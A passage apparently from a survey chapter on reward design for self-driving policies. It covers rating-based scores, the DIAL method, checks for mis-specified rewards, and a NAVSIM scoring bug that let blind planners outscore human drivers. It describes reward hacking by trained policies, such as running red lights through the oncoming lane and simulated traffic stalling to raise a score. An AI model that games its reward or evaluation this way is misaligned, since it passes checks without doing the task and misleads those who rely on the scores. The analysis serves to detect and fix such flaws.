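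Suppose the plan is 6 metres ahead of a path rated 10 at both 3 and 5 seconds, and no other rated path is near. At 3 seconds e is 1.5, so the plan gets 3.2 points. At 5 seconds it is within the tolerance and gets 10. Its score is the average, 6.6.

The lengthwise tolerance is generous. If the best-rated path stops two metres short of the crossing, a plan that stops a metre and a half onto it still gets 10. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the rules of a public competition on these scenes, attributes the wide tolerance to the difficulty of judging depth from cameras. The rules also match each plan to the closest rated path, not the one that gives the highest value, which matters when a good and a bad path lie close together. The formula measures only distances and has no test for collisions. It assumes that the raters were right and that a plan near a good path is also good.

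A simulator test in the supplement to the paper's later version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), provides some evidence for the first assumption. The car followed the rated paths while other road users reacted. The top-rated path was also the best by the simulator's measures, such as collisions and progress, in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the path ranked best by distance error. This supports the raters' judgement of the paths they saw, but the test did not cover new plans that fall between those paths.

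### DIAL and its eight intents

Lu, Huang and colleagues found in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the recorded human drives score only 8.13 out of 10 on the rated scenes. Better driving than the recording is therefore possible, but a policy trained by imitation rarely produces it. It is trained on one drive per scene, so its samples cluster around one manoeuvre. At the crossing, sixteen samples might be sixteen slightly different early stops with almost the same RFS, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Even when Lu and colleagues drew up to 128 plans per scene from each of four such models and counted only the best plan for each scene, the average stayed below 8.13.

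Their method, DIAL, makes the policy propose different manoeuvres before reinforcement learning begins.

1. Rules assign each recorded drive one of eight intents from the shape of its path: cruise, accelerate, decelerate, change lane left, change lane right, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn.
2. The policy learns to reproduce the drive when given the intent. Training sometimes leaves the intent out, so the policy also learns to plan without one. At sampling time, the method combines the two predictions to steer the plan towards the chosen intent, a technique called classifier-free guidance.
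3. For each scene, the policy produces two plans per intent, and GRPO compares all 16 in one group using a modified RFS.
4. In use, a small classifier picks the intent from what the cameras show, and the policy produces a single plan.

With the intents alone, the samples included much better plans. The best of about eight samples now matched the human recording, and the best of 128 spread over all eight intents reached 9.14. A car can't choose its plan this way because picking the best sample requires the ratings, so reinforcement learning has to make the better plans more likely.

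Lu and colleagues trained on 338 of their 438 rated scenes and held out the other 100. The policy's RFS rose from 7.696 to 8.211 on the held-out scenes and from 7.369 to 8.631 on the full set, which includes the training scenes. The gain on the full set is more than twice as large, so much of the improvement did not carry over to new scenes. The held-out score is probably slightly too high, because they used the same 100 scenes to compare settings and choose which saved version of the policy to report.

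Mixing the intents within each group mattered. When all 16 plans for a scene shared one intent, no version scored above 7.992, and every version's score later fell. In the version where the classifier picked the intent, RFS kept rising on the training scenes but fell on the held-out ones. Lu and colleagues call this a signature of reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward through behaviour its designers did not intend, though ordinary overfitting to 338 scenes would look the same.

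### Two loopholes in the rating score

Xu and colleagues observe that a competition entry trained on RFS gained more from reinforcement learning than one trained on distance error, as one would expect when the reward is also the evaluation metric. Lu and colleagues identified two gaps in the score and designed their training reward to close them.

First, RFS scores a plan only at the 3-second and 5-second points. A car travelling at a steady 40 km/h covers 33 metres before the first of these, and the plan can swerve in that distance without lowering its score as long as it is back in position by 3 seconds. The training reward therefore scores the plan at every second from 1 to 5.

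The second is the maximum over the rated paths. A plan needs to match only one of them, so the policy can aim at whichever highly rated path is easiest to reproduce in the training scenes. Lu and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted sum:

R = Σ_p w_p y_p d_p, where w_p = exp(τ y_p) / Σ_q exp(τ y_q)

Here y_p is the rating of path p, d_p falls from 1 towards 0 as the plan moves away from that path, and τ now controls how strongly the weights favour the best rating. With ratings of 10, 7 and 4 and τ = 0.3, the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.11. A plan that matches only the path rated 7 used to get 70% of the reward for matching the best one, and now gets 28%. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the policy can't change them by steering towards a particular path. As a side effect, when two good paths run close together, a plan within reach of both gets a higher reward than one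 that follows either alone.

| Training reward | Best held-out RFS |
|---|---|
| Standard RFS | 7.990 |
| Extra time points only | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum only (τ = 1) | 8.147 |
| Both (τ = 1) | 8.130 |
| Both (τ = 0.3) | 8.211 |

The weighted sum accounts for most of the gain. The extra time points seem to have no effect, but the test was unlikely to show a benefit because it uses standard RFS, which ignores what happens between the two time points it scores.

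### Rewards for language outputs

Many driving models output words as well as a path, and the two can disagree. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which a car has been waiting at a traffic light that is now green. The model outputs "accelerate", then a path along which the car barely moves.

Their own model first outputs a manoeuvre, with a speed part and a direction part, and then a path. One reward compares the manoeuvre with the recorded driver's. A second adds the path's RFS to a check that the path is consistent with the manoeuvre, with the check given half the weight of the RFS. For this check, a program infers a manoeuvre from the path. For example, a path counts as stopping if the car never exceeds 1.3 m/s and moves less than two metres. A left turn and a lane change to the left can look the same without a view of the road, so the program accepts either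 as "left". GRPO standardises the two rewards separately, so that the first changes only the manoeuvre and the second only the path.

After imitation learning, 91.3% of paths matched the stated manoeuvre by this measure. Training on RFS alone improved RFS but lowered the match rate to 88.5%. Adding the consistency check raised the match rate to 98.8% and RFS slightly, from 8.009 to 8.052. With all the rewards, RFS reached 8.060. The reinforcement learning used only 479 rated examples.

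The rule checks whether the path carries out the manoeuvre, not whether the manoeuvre is right. A model that outputs "accelerate" and drives at the pedestrian passes the check, and only the other rewards can penalise it. The manoeuvre reward also treats the recorded driver's choice as the correct one, which is the assumption RFS was meant to remove.

Free-text answers to questions about a driving scene are hard to check by rule because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *OmniDrive-R1* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) uses a large model to turn open questions into multiple-choice or true-or-false ones, so a program can compare the chosen option with the known answer.

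*Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* studies Google's Gemma models on multiple-choice questions, each paired with images from eight cameras. The reward was +2 for a correct option, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for an unreadable answer, with smaller amounts for format. Training with GRPO raised accuracy on 5,519 test questions from 73.78% to 75.43%. The model corrected 215 wrong answers but got 124 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. All but two of the corrected answers had been readable before training, so training changed which options the model chose, not just how it formatted its answers.

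The reward doesn't depend on which images support an answer, so the model may have made better use of the relevant camera or only learned which options tend to be correct. The evaluation program could also replace a missing camera view with a black image, and it kept no record of which questions this affected. Checking whether an answer depends on the right images would take a different test, such as hiding the camera view that contains the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes.

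The average also combines a gain in accuracy of 5.93 percentage points on routine perception and prediction with a drop of 1.82 points on predicting hazards. The paper attributes this difference to a reward that counts every question equally. That is plausible, but the drop amounts to 12 of 659 answers in one of 13 categories, so it could be chance.

OmniDrive-R1 includes a reward meant to encourage the model to look in the right place. The model can zoom in on part of an image and label what is there, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, scores how well the label fits the crop. This learned reward measures whether the crop looks like its label, but not whether it is relevant to the question. To discourage unnecessary zooming, each further zoom in the same answer earns less. Zhang and colleagues use this reward only in the first stage of training, on general images. In the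 second stage, on driving questions, they reward only the answer and its format.

### Learned scorers in place of a simulator

A rule can also supply training examples for a network that then replaces it. This is useful where simulation is slow or the other road users are unlabelled. In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained a "reward world model" that uses camera images and a planned path to predict eight of the nine NAVSIM subscores that make up EPDMS. They left out the ninth, extended comfort, because it requires two simulations per scene.

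Such a network must be trained on examples of bad driving to recognise it. Jiang and colleagues had the simulator score half-finished plans from their policy, typical human paths applied to other scenes, and plans from several starting positions. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) does this more systematically, shifting the human path sideways and lengthwise in graded steps and labelling the results with the benchmark's own software. A rule produces the training labels in both cases, but no rule checks the network's predictions during policy training, so Yang and colleagues class the reward world model as a learned reward.

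On the first stage of navhard, training against the reward world model raised the policy's EPDMS only from 74.4 to 74.9. Progress rose from 83.9 to 96.2, but the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.3 to 96.9 and the score for staying on the road fell from 92.4 to 91.3. This may be due to the form of the reward, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a weighted sum of the predicted subscores, whereas EPDMS multiplies by the collision and road terms. Girgis and colleagues saw a similar shift towards progress when they trained on a weighted sum. Errors in the reward world model are another possible cause, but Jiang and colleagues don't report its accuracy. They also kept an imitation loss alongside the reward and tried three weights for it. With two of those weights, the policy ended below its starting score.

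*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a vision-language model that judges a path from the front camera image. The model agreed with the rule-based result in 80.6% of cases on collisions and 81.2% on staying on the road. Using it to pick the best of four plans raised PDMS by 0.2 points out of a possible 2.7.

The learned score worked better as a training reward than for picking a single plan. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, the policy's driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4 with the learned reward and to 55.0 with the rule-based one, so the learned reward gave about three quarters of the rule-based gain. Perhaps its errors partly cancel out over many training groups, whereas picking a plan depends on one judgement.

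Chen and colleagues also added a score for legality, covering red lights and solid lane markings, which PDMS does not measure. A larger vision-language model produced the labels from the image with the path drawn on it. The scorer's 97.6% accuracy on legality therefore measures agreement with that model, whose mistakes count as correct answers.

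## Rewards that prefer the wrong driving

The policies that sat through green lights under Roach's reward did so because the rule itself gave waiting a higher total than driving, not because they exploited a bug in the program. The first premise of the safety argument, that the rule rewards what we want, was therefore false. Anyone can test this premise before training by choosing two drives that everyone would rank in the same order and calculating the reward for each.

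### Flawed rewards, flawed environments and reward hacking

A reward is mis-specified if it ranks some worse behaviour above some better behaviour, even if nobody ever trains on it. Reward hacking occurs when a trained policy gains reward through behaviour its designers did not intend. For example, the gaps that DIAL closed in Waymo's rater score were flaws in the score's formula, whether or not a policy ever exploited them.

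The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), following Skalse and colleagues, formally defines a reward as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, which measures what people want. The book adds that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. Finding a flaw is therefore unsurprising, and its importance depends on how badly the reward misranks driving and how easily training finds the error.

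A policy can also do something unintended under a good reward if the environment is flawed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising cases, distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the reward was flawed because researchers used the game's score, which was a poor measure of winning. The policy circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In a game of hide-and-seek, the seekers' reward for finding the hiders was what the designers wanted, but the physics engine let players push themselves along while standing on a box. The seekers learned to surf on boxes to get past the hiders' walls.

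The line between a flawed environment and a flawed reward is fuzzy, and sometimes a case can be classified only by how it was fixed. In one StarCraft experiment, the trained players left the area in which the learning system controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well. The researchers changed how the area's boundary worked so that the built-in AI could no longer step in, so Dharna and colleagues count the case as a flawed environment. It would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalised leaving the area instead.

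In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. In early experiments, the cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the simulator put no limit on grip, not because of a flaw in the reward for reaching the next waypoint. The researchers capped each car's acceleration at μg, where g is gravity and μ is a friction coefficient drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.3, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide. A penalty for fast cornering might have hidden the problem, but the policy would still have learned the wrong physics.

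### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Much of the current thinking about faulty driving rewards goes back to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021). They reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, and studied ten of them closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They then drew up eight checks, of which only the fourth needs a training run.

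| Check | What to look for | What they found, or their example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 papers did this |
| 2. Wrong order | People agree which drive is better, and the reward ranks the other higher | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | The reward breaks even at a crash rate nobody would accept | All 9 |
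| 4. Learnable loophole | A trained policy has a bad habit that the reward encourages | A racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing outcome | The reward ignores something people care about | With no term for passengers, violent braking costs nothing |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car |
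| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the trained policy looks right | All 8 groups that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks shows that something is wrong with the reward. The last four are warnings.

Shaping means adding hints to the reward so that the policy learns faster. One paper penalised changing lanes, which is usually reasonable, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some methods of adding hints guarantee that the best policies stay the same. None of the eight closely studied papers that used hints mentioned such a guarantee, or separated the hints from the reward they were meant to support.

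Designing rewards by trial and error is harder to criticize, since most engineering works that way. The objection is that designers fix only the faults they happen to see with one learning algorithm and one length of training, and the reward is then used elsewhere. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect this is because designers had already noticed the obvious ones and adjusted the reward to remove them.

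For the second check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Suppose a reward gives 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts 40 for a crash. The crashing car gets 50 − 40 = 10 points and the parked car gets 0. Seven of the nine rewards for which they could do this calculation scored the crashing car higher.

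### The crash rate at which a reward breaks even

The two remaining rewards put the parked car ahead of the crashing one, but that leaves open how much risk they accept. To find out, Knox and colleagues borrowed a method from utility theory. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and suppose a policy arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The reward is indifferent between sending this policy out and leaving the car parked when

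p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

Rearranging gives the number of safe arrivals per crash at this break-even point:

p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(parked))

Each safe trip covers the full distance d and each crashing trip covers half of it, so the distance driven per crash is d × (p / (1 − p) + 0.5), where p is the probability that a trip is safe.

Suppose a reward for a 10-kilometre trip gives 100 points in total for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing. If crashes happen halfway through the trip on average, a policy that crashes once every 15 kilometres scores the same as a parked car, and any policy that crashes less often scores better. To move that break-even point to one crash per 500,000 kilometres, the crash penalty would have to cancel the points from about 50,000 arrivals, which is about 5 million points.

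The published rewards fell far short of this. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk teenagers by taking the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplying it by 37, an estimate of the extra risk from driving over the alcohol limit. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that, and even the strictest favoured deploying a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often. The comparison is rough, because police reports miss minor bumps and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, but neither problem seems able to account for a factor of 2,000.

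A penalty of five million points seems excessive mainly because the scale is arbitrary. If a 10-kilometre trip is worth 20 dollars, the penalty comes to about a million dollars. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money for this reason, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. Most crashes kill nobody, so a million dollars per crash might even be too much, but people can debate a dollar figure. They found other outcomes harder to value in money. For example, a reward for the share of the route completed gives the same average to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though they would much rather use the second.

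Heavy crash penalties may teach a car not to move. A policy crashes often early in training, so with a realistic penalty it correctly learns that parking is better than driving, and a parked car gets no driving experience to learn from. Knox and colleagues take this problem seriously but don't think it justifies a lenient reward, because the true reward describes the task and should be the same for every driver, even though the penalty a policy can learn under depends on how well it already drives. They suggest starting with a policy that is already good, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

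The problem remains even though most driving policies now learn by imitation first and start out reasonably competent, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose six of eight rollouts arrive, one stays parked and one crashes. If the crash scores −100, the parked car gets an advantage of −0.90, and training discourages parking. If the crash scores −5 million, the arrivals and the parked car all get about +0.38, so training encourages parking as much as driving. In a group with seven arrivals, one parked car and no crash, the parked car gets −2.6, so training discourages parking again. A realistic crash penalty therefore suits GRPO only once most groups are free of crashes, which supports raising the penalty gradually.

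### PDMS and the parked car

The test works just as well on current benchmarks. A car that stands still scores 7/12 on PDMS, the same average score as a policy that drives perfectly in 58% of scenes and causes a crash in the other 42%. On the extended score, standing still scores the same as driving perfectly in 69% of scenes and causing a crash in the other 31%.

This calculation assumes that the car is stationary when the scene begins, but a car travelling at 40 km/h makes some progress while braking. It also assumes that the crashing policy gets full marks whenever it does not crash. If that policy averaged 0.95 in those scenes, it could crash in only 39% of scenes before scoring below the parked car.

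According to *NAVSIM*, the scorer also discards low or negative progress scores when the planner that sets the standard could safely have covered less than 5 metres. A car waiting in a queue should therefore not lose points for standing still. If such scenes make up a tenth of the test and count as full progress, as the designers seem to have intended, the parked car's average rises from 0.58 to 0.63. Their share of the standard test set is probably small, because the designers removed most scenes in which the car hardly moves.

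Nobody would submit a parked car to a benchmark, so how PDMS weighs crashes against progress matters more for policies near the top. If a nearly perfect policy starts to cause a crash in one more scene per hundred, it loses about one point out of 100, which it can win back by raising its progress by 2.4 percentage points in the remaining scenes. The designers did not offer PDMS as a measure of whether a car should be on the road, and two policies with equal scores can differ a good deal in safety, so the collision subscore is worth checking separately.

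Part of this problem is easy to fix. The closed-loop score of nuPlan, on which PDMS is modelled, includes a multiplier that sets the score to zero when the car fails to make progress. This removes the reward for standing still, but it doesn't increase the penalty for crashing, and it gives a parked car a score of zero even if the policy cannot drive safely.

CARLA's driving score ranks a car that drives above one that stays parked, no matter how often the first car crashes. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies the score by 0.5 for each pedestrian the car hits, 0.6 for each vehicle it hits and 0.7 for each red light it runs. A car that completes its route scores 50 out of 100 if it hits one pedestrian and about 0.1 if it hits ten, while a car that never sets off scores 0. This ranking is tolerable in a contest between policies that all have to drive, but the score can't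 help anyone decide whether to deploy one of them.

### Speeding, waiting and endless lane changes

Later reviews found many of the same faults in rewards used for training. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If the reward subtracts 1 point for every second of delay and 50 for a collision, the car scores higher by driving into the obstacle than by waiting more than 50 seconds. They also found nine papers whose rewards left out comfort.

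Their review criticises the common practice of giving every collision the same penalty, however fast the car was going. At the pedestrian crossing, this means a car that can no longer stop in time gains no reward by braking, even though braking might save the pedestrian's life. PDMS has this flaw too, since it gives 0 for hitting a pedestrian at any speed. Abouelazm and colleagues cite an alternative in which the penalty grows with the square of the car's speed at impact.

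Other rewards have the opposite problem and encourage the car to do nothing. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists several reward terms in use, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car gets this bonus in full. Whether the whole reward is mis-specified depends on whether the terms for progress outweigh this bonus.

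*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers adjusted such terms by trial and error on a simulated highway. They first rewarded speed highly, and the policy learned only to accelerate, so it soon crashed. They lowered that reward, and the vehicles later learned to change lanes to survive longer, but got stuck moving back and forth between two or three lanes when there was no traffic beside them. The researchers then added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane.

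This seems to have stopped the endless lane changes, but by the standards of Knox and colleagues it is a hint about how to drive, which could change which policy is best. For example, a car that needs to pass a slow lorry now loses some reward by doing so. A small penalty for each lane change would have addressed the problem more directly, though it would also have discouraged necessary lane changes.

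### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

The Tartu study shows in more detail how a policy finds a gap in a reward. Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-driving car on the streets of Tartu, so they trained policies by self-play on a map with 436 kilometres of the city's lanes. Up to 32 vehicles at a time drove in a small part of the map, alongside parked cars and pedestrians on fixed paths. As in GIGAFLOW, most terms of the reward had random weights that differed from car to car. For testing, they set the weights to their maximum:

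- The car gets 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. Waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit.
- Hitting another vehicle or the edge of the road costs 1 + 0.1v, where v is the car's speed in metres per second.
- Crossing a traffic light's stop line while the light is red costs 1.
- Accelerating, braking or cornering at more than 3 m/s² costs 0.01 per time step of a tenth of a second.
- Smaller terms reward keeping to the middle of the lane, pointing along it and moving at 2.5 m/s or more.

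This reward deducts 2.1 points for a crash at 40 km/h, about as much as a car earns from eight waypoints. If we ignore the smaller terms, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car goes more than about 42 seconds between crashes. The reward would fail the drunk-teenager test by a huge margin. Yet self-play with this kind of reward can produce cars that rarely crash, as OpenGigaflow's 680,000 kilometres between infractions show. A car can usually avoid a crash without losing much progress, so the careful policy still gets the highest reward. The break-even rate measures how the reward would trade crashes against progress if a policy had to choose, not how often the best policy crashes. It matters when driving safely means giving up a lot of progress, such as when a car has to wait a long time for a gap in traffic.

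Both policies trained in Tartu did poorly in CARLA, with driving scores of 29 and 30 on test routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93, partly because they ran red lights. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 of these violations by one of the two policies and found two causes.

In about 16% of them, the policy had hacked the reward. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the reward penalises the car for touching the line while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to move into that lane, drive past the end of the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty.

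The reward penalizes driving the wrong way along a lane, but this was not enough, apparently because the penalty is at most 0.025 points per time step. If the program compares the car's direction with that of the oncoming lane, the penalty for one second there is about 0.25 points, compared with 1 for crossing the red line. Reaching the next waypoint sooner can add up to 0.25 points, so the gain from the detour can offset its penalty.

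The remaining 84% or so involved no trick. The cars had already crossed the stop line when the light turned from green through yellow to red. The training reward penalises a car only for touching the line while the light is red, but CARLA records a violation if the car is not fully inside the junction when the light changes. A car that is past the line when the light turns red has not obviously done anything wrong, so these cases reflect the mismatch between the two rules more than bad behaviour by the policy. If the researchers had looked only at the number of violations, they might have concluded that reward hacking was about six times as common as it was.

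GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights in the same tests, even though Sisask and colleagues believe that its lights and penalties worked in much the same way. If so, similar mis-specified rewards led to hacking in one training run and hardly any in the other. The two projects differ in their maps, model size and amount of training, and the study does not establish which difference mattered. In any case, good driving by one policy is weak evidence that its reward is sound.

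The proposed fix adds a penalty for driving through a junction from any lane while its light is red, so a car could no longer avoid a penalty by using the oncoming lane. The program would also have to record when each car entered the junction, or it would penalize cars that crossed the line legally just before the light turned red.

The policy also ignored stop signs, for a different reason. The map of Tartu uses the same symbol for the lines at stop signs and yield signs. Yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers treated all these lines as yield lines and gave no penalty for crossing them. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to interact with and drove on as it would at a yield sign. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

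A further test suggests that the stop lines had little or no effect on the policy. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road with a stop line met a car on the main road. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. That works among copies of the same policy, but a human driver on the side road would expect the other car to keep going.

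The result was similar at pedestrian crossings. The reward had no term for letting pedestrians cross, and the policy stopped for 39% of those waiting at the kerb. When a pedestrian was already walking, the policy drove in front of them in 15% of the scenes, stopped before the crossing in 14%, and passed behind them in the rest.

The researchers suggest a penalty for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Yielding at a stop line is harder to reward because they have not yet found a general way to decide whether a car has yielded. They suggest combining self-play with recordings of human drivers so the policy can learn the custom from examples. That may well work, but it gives up some of the advantage of a verifiable reward because nobody will have written down the rule the policy should follow.

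### Simulated traffic that raised its score by stalling

A flawed score can also affect the other vehicles in a simulator, which are part of the test for the policy being evaluated. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a model that generates traffic from recordings and lets engineers adjust how each vehicle drives by asking for a higher score on safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration. The names are a little misleading because each score is a negative sum of penalties. The speed score penalizes moving and turning quickly, so a higher score means slower driving, and a stationary vehicle gets the best possible score.

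To measure how well the controls work, Lu and colleagues generated the same traffic with and without a request and compared the scores. An early version of the model seemed to respond to the speed control about six times as strongly as the final one. They then counted the stalled vehicles (those that moved less than 10 centimetres in a time step), compared the vehicles' average speed with that in the recordings, and measured how many had left the road after eight seconds.

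| Version of the model | Rise in speed score | Stalled | Speed relative to recordings | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 40,000 training steps | +51.3 | 75.9% | 61% | 34.6% |
| Later, 200,000 steps | +9.5 | 65.4% | 94% | 32.9% |
| Final, 200,000 steps | +8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% | 32.5% |

The early version had raised its score largely by stopping traffic, which is clearest from the average speed. The share of stalled vehicles is harder to interpret on its own. In the final model, about 63% of vehicles count as stalled even when nobody asks for slower driving, presumably because many are parked or waiting. The share of vehicles off the road hardly differs between versions, so checking only that measure would not have revealed the problem.

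Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the case is unusual because their model does not learn by maximising a reward. It learns to reproduce recorded driving that goes with a given score, and the engineer's request then pushes it towards higher scores. They contrast the early version with their final method, which labels safe and unsafe driving with smooth curves instead of fixed thresholds. But the later version still used the fixed thresholds, and its vehicles kept 94% of their recorded speed. Longer training or other changes therefore seem to have fixed most of the stalling.

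## When the scoring program is at fault

A rule can rank driving sensibly and still produce misleading scores if the program miscalculates them. Roach's reward for matching a target speed, by contrast, was itself a bad rule, as anyone could show by adding up the points for a car that waits. A miscalculation also requires no learning, unlike the failure in Tartu, where the policy learned to exploit a gap in its reward by driving around the end of a stop line. Someone can find a miscalculation by working out what a drive should score and comparing that with the program's output.

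*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) reported a fault in NAVSIM's scoring program. The fault affects the second premise of the safety argument, that the scorer measures the outcome correctly.

### Two blind planners that outscored human drivers

Wei and colleagues wrote a planner called Ignore-All, which uses the car's current speed but no information about the route or other road users. It drives straight ahead and adjusts its speed towards 54 km/h. They installed NAVSIM 2.2 with the software versions given in its public instructions and computed the extended score, EPDMS, on all 12,146 scenes of navtest. They used only the first stage of the test.

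Ignore-All scored 79.6, more than the replayed human drives (74.0) and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed (67.1). It still beat the human drives by 5.9 points when the other cars repeated their recorded movements instead of reacting to the tested car, so its lead did not depend on other cars getting out of its way. The scorer was still taking traffic into account, because its collision results improved when the researchers gave it plans in which the car stood still.

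A straight path might also have earned credit by luck. To check this, Wei and colleagues wrote a second blind planner that follows the route on the map but, like the first, ignores everyone else. It scored 79.2. The last column of the table shows the scores after they replaced the faulty part of the calculation.

| Planner | Affected set-up | Faulty part replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
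| Blind, follows the route | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human replay | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive (learned) | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 67.1 | 86.2 |

### How a bad speed estimate became a pass

1. A plan is a list of positions, but the simulation also needs the car's speed along the way. NAVSIM estimates it by fitting a speed profile to the positions, which involves solving a system of linear equations.
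2. The program solves the equations with a standard function, the pseudoinverse, from the numerical library NumPy. In the affected set-up, this function can return absurd answers. In one example, it gave a starting speed of −491 m/s and accelerations of up to 306,000 m/s². An accurate solution of the same equations gave 12.5 m/s and at most about 1 m/s².
3. The simulated car follows these speeds off the road. In a set of 32 scenes, the planned paths ended a median of 20 metres from the start, while the simulated cars ended a median of 5.1 kilometres away.
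4. The scorer processes the human driver's path in the same way, so the simulated human also leaves the road and gets 0 for staying on it, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane.
5. Because the human has these zeros too, the forgiveness rule in EPDMS changes the tested planner's zeros to passes. For Ignore-All, it did this to each of the three subscores in more than 99.9% of scenes.

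With those three subscores fixed at 1, the formula becomes

EPDMS = NC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2 + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

and no longer checks whether the car is on the road. Collisions still count, but a car several kilometres away has little to hit. This may explain why the order came out almost upside down. Ignore-All's simulated car strayed a median of 68 kilometres from its plan and failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes. PDM-Closed's strayed 4 kilometres and failed in 16.7%.

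Reweighting the subscores could not have fixed the score. In 574 scenes with a car close in front, Wei and colleagues found no weighting that put PDM-Closed more than 0.17 points ahead of Ignore-All.

They also describe the fault in general terms. Let T(x, s) be the drive that the scorer simulates from path x in scene s, and let m_j be the subscore for requirement j. With forgiveness, a planner with path x_a, compared with a human path x_r, receives

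- 1, if m_j(T(x_r, s)) = 0
- m_j(T(x_a, s)), otherwise

If T goes wrong for both paths and the human's subscore is 0 on most of the requirements that normally penalise bad driving, the planner passes those requirements whatever path it proposed. Wei and colleagues call this shared-failure forgiveness collapse. It does not occur if the scorer evaluates the human path independently of T, or if the human path fails only in isolated cases.

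### Removing one cause at a time

With forgiveness switched off, human replay and Ignore-All both scored 0.00 and PDM-Closed scored 0.09, because almost every simulated car had left the road. A numerical error had caused this, and forgiveness had hidden it by giving the planners plausible scores.

Wei and colleagues then kept forgiveness on and calculated speeds directly from the distances between successive positions, for both the human's path and the planner's. The last column of the table above shows the scores from this diagnostic. As expected, the blind planner that follows the route now scores well above Ignore-All but far below the planners that take account of traffic. A narrower repair, which replaced the original calculation only when the simulated car strayed more than 100 metres from its plan or jumped more than 50 metres in one step, gave nearly the same scores.

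They also tried two other ways of solving the equations, then ran the unchanged scorer with newer software libraries. This test used the 450 starting scenes of navhard. A runaway is a simulated drive that strays far from its plan.

| Set-up | Ignore-All | Human replay | PDM-Closed | Runaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 81.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 99.8% |
| Equations solved directly | 43.9 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 0% |
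| Pseudoinverse for symmetric matrices | 45.7 | 66.1 | 59.2 | 0% |
| Newer libraries, original solver | 12.5 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 0% |

All three changes eliminated the runaways and ranked Ignore-All last, which is strong evidence that the unstable fit triggered the problem. Scores still differ by more than 30 points between set-ups, so someone who replaces only the solver can't compare their results with other people's.

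### Which published scores are affected

The fault depends on the computer as well as the software. In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) replayed the human drives from NAVSIM's 103,288 training scenes on an older Intel processor. No replay strayed more than 5.53 metres from its plan, and with the software versions from the audit, changing the solver did not alter any of the human drives' scores.

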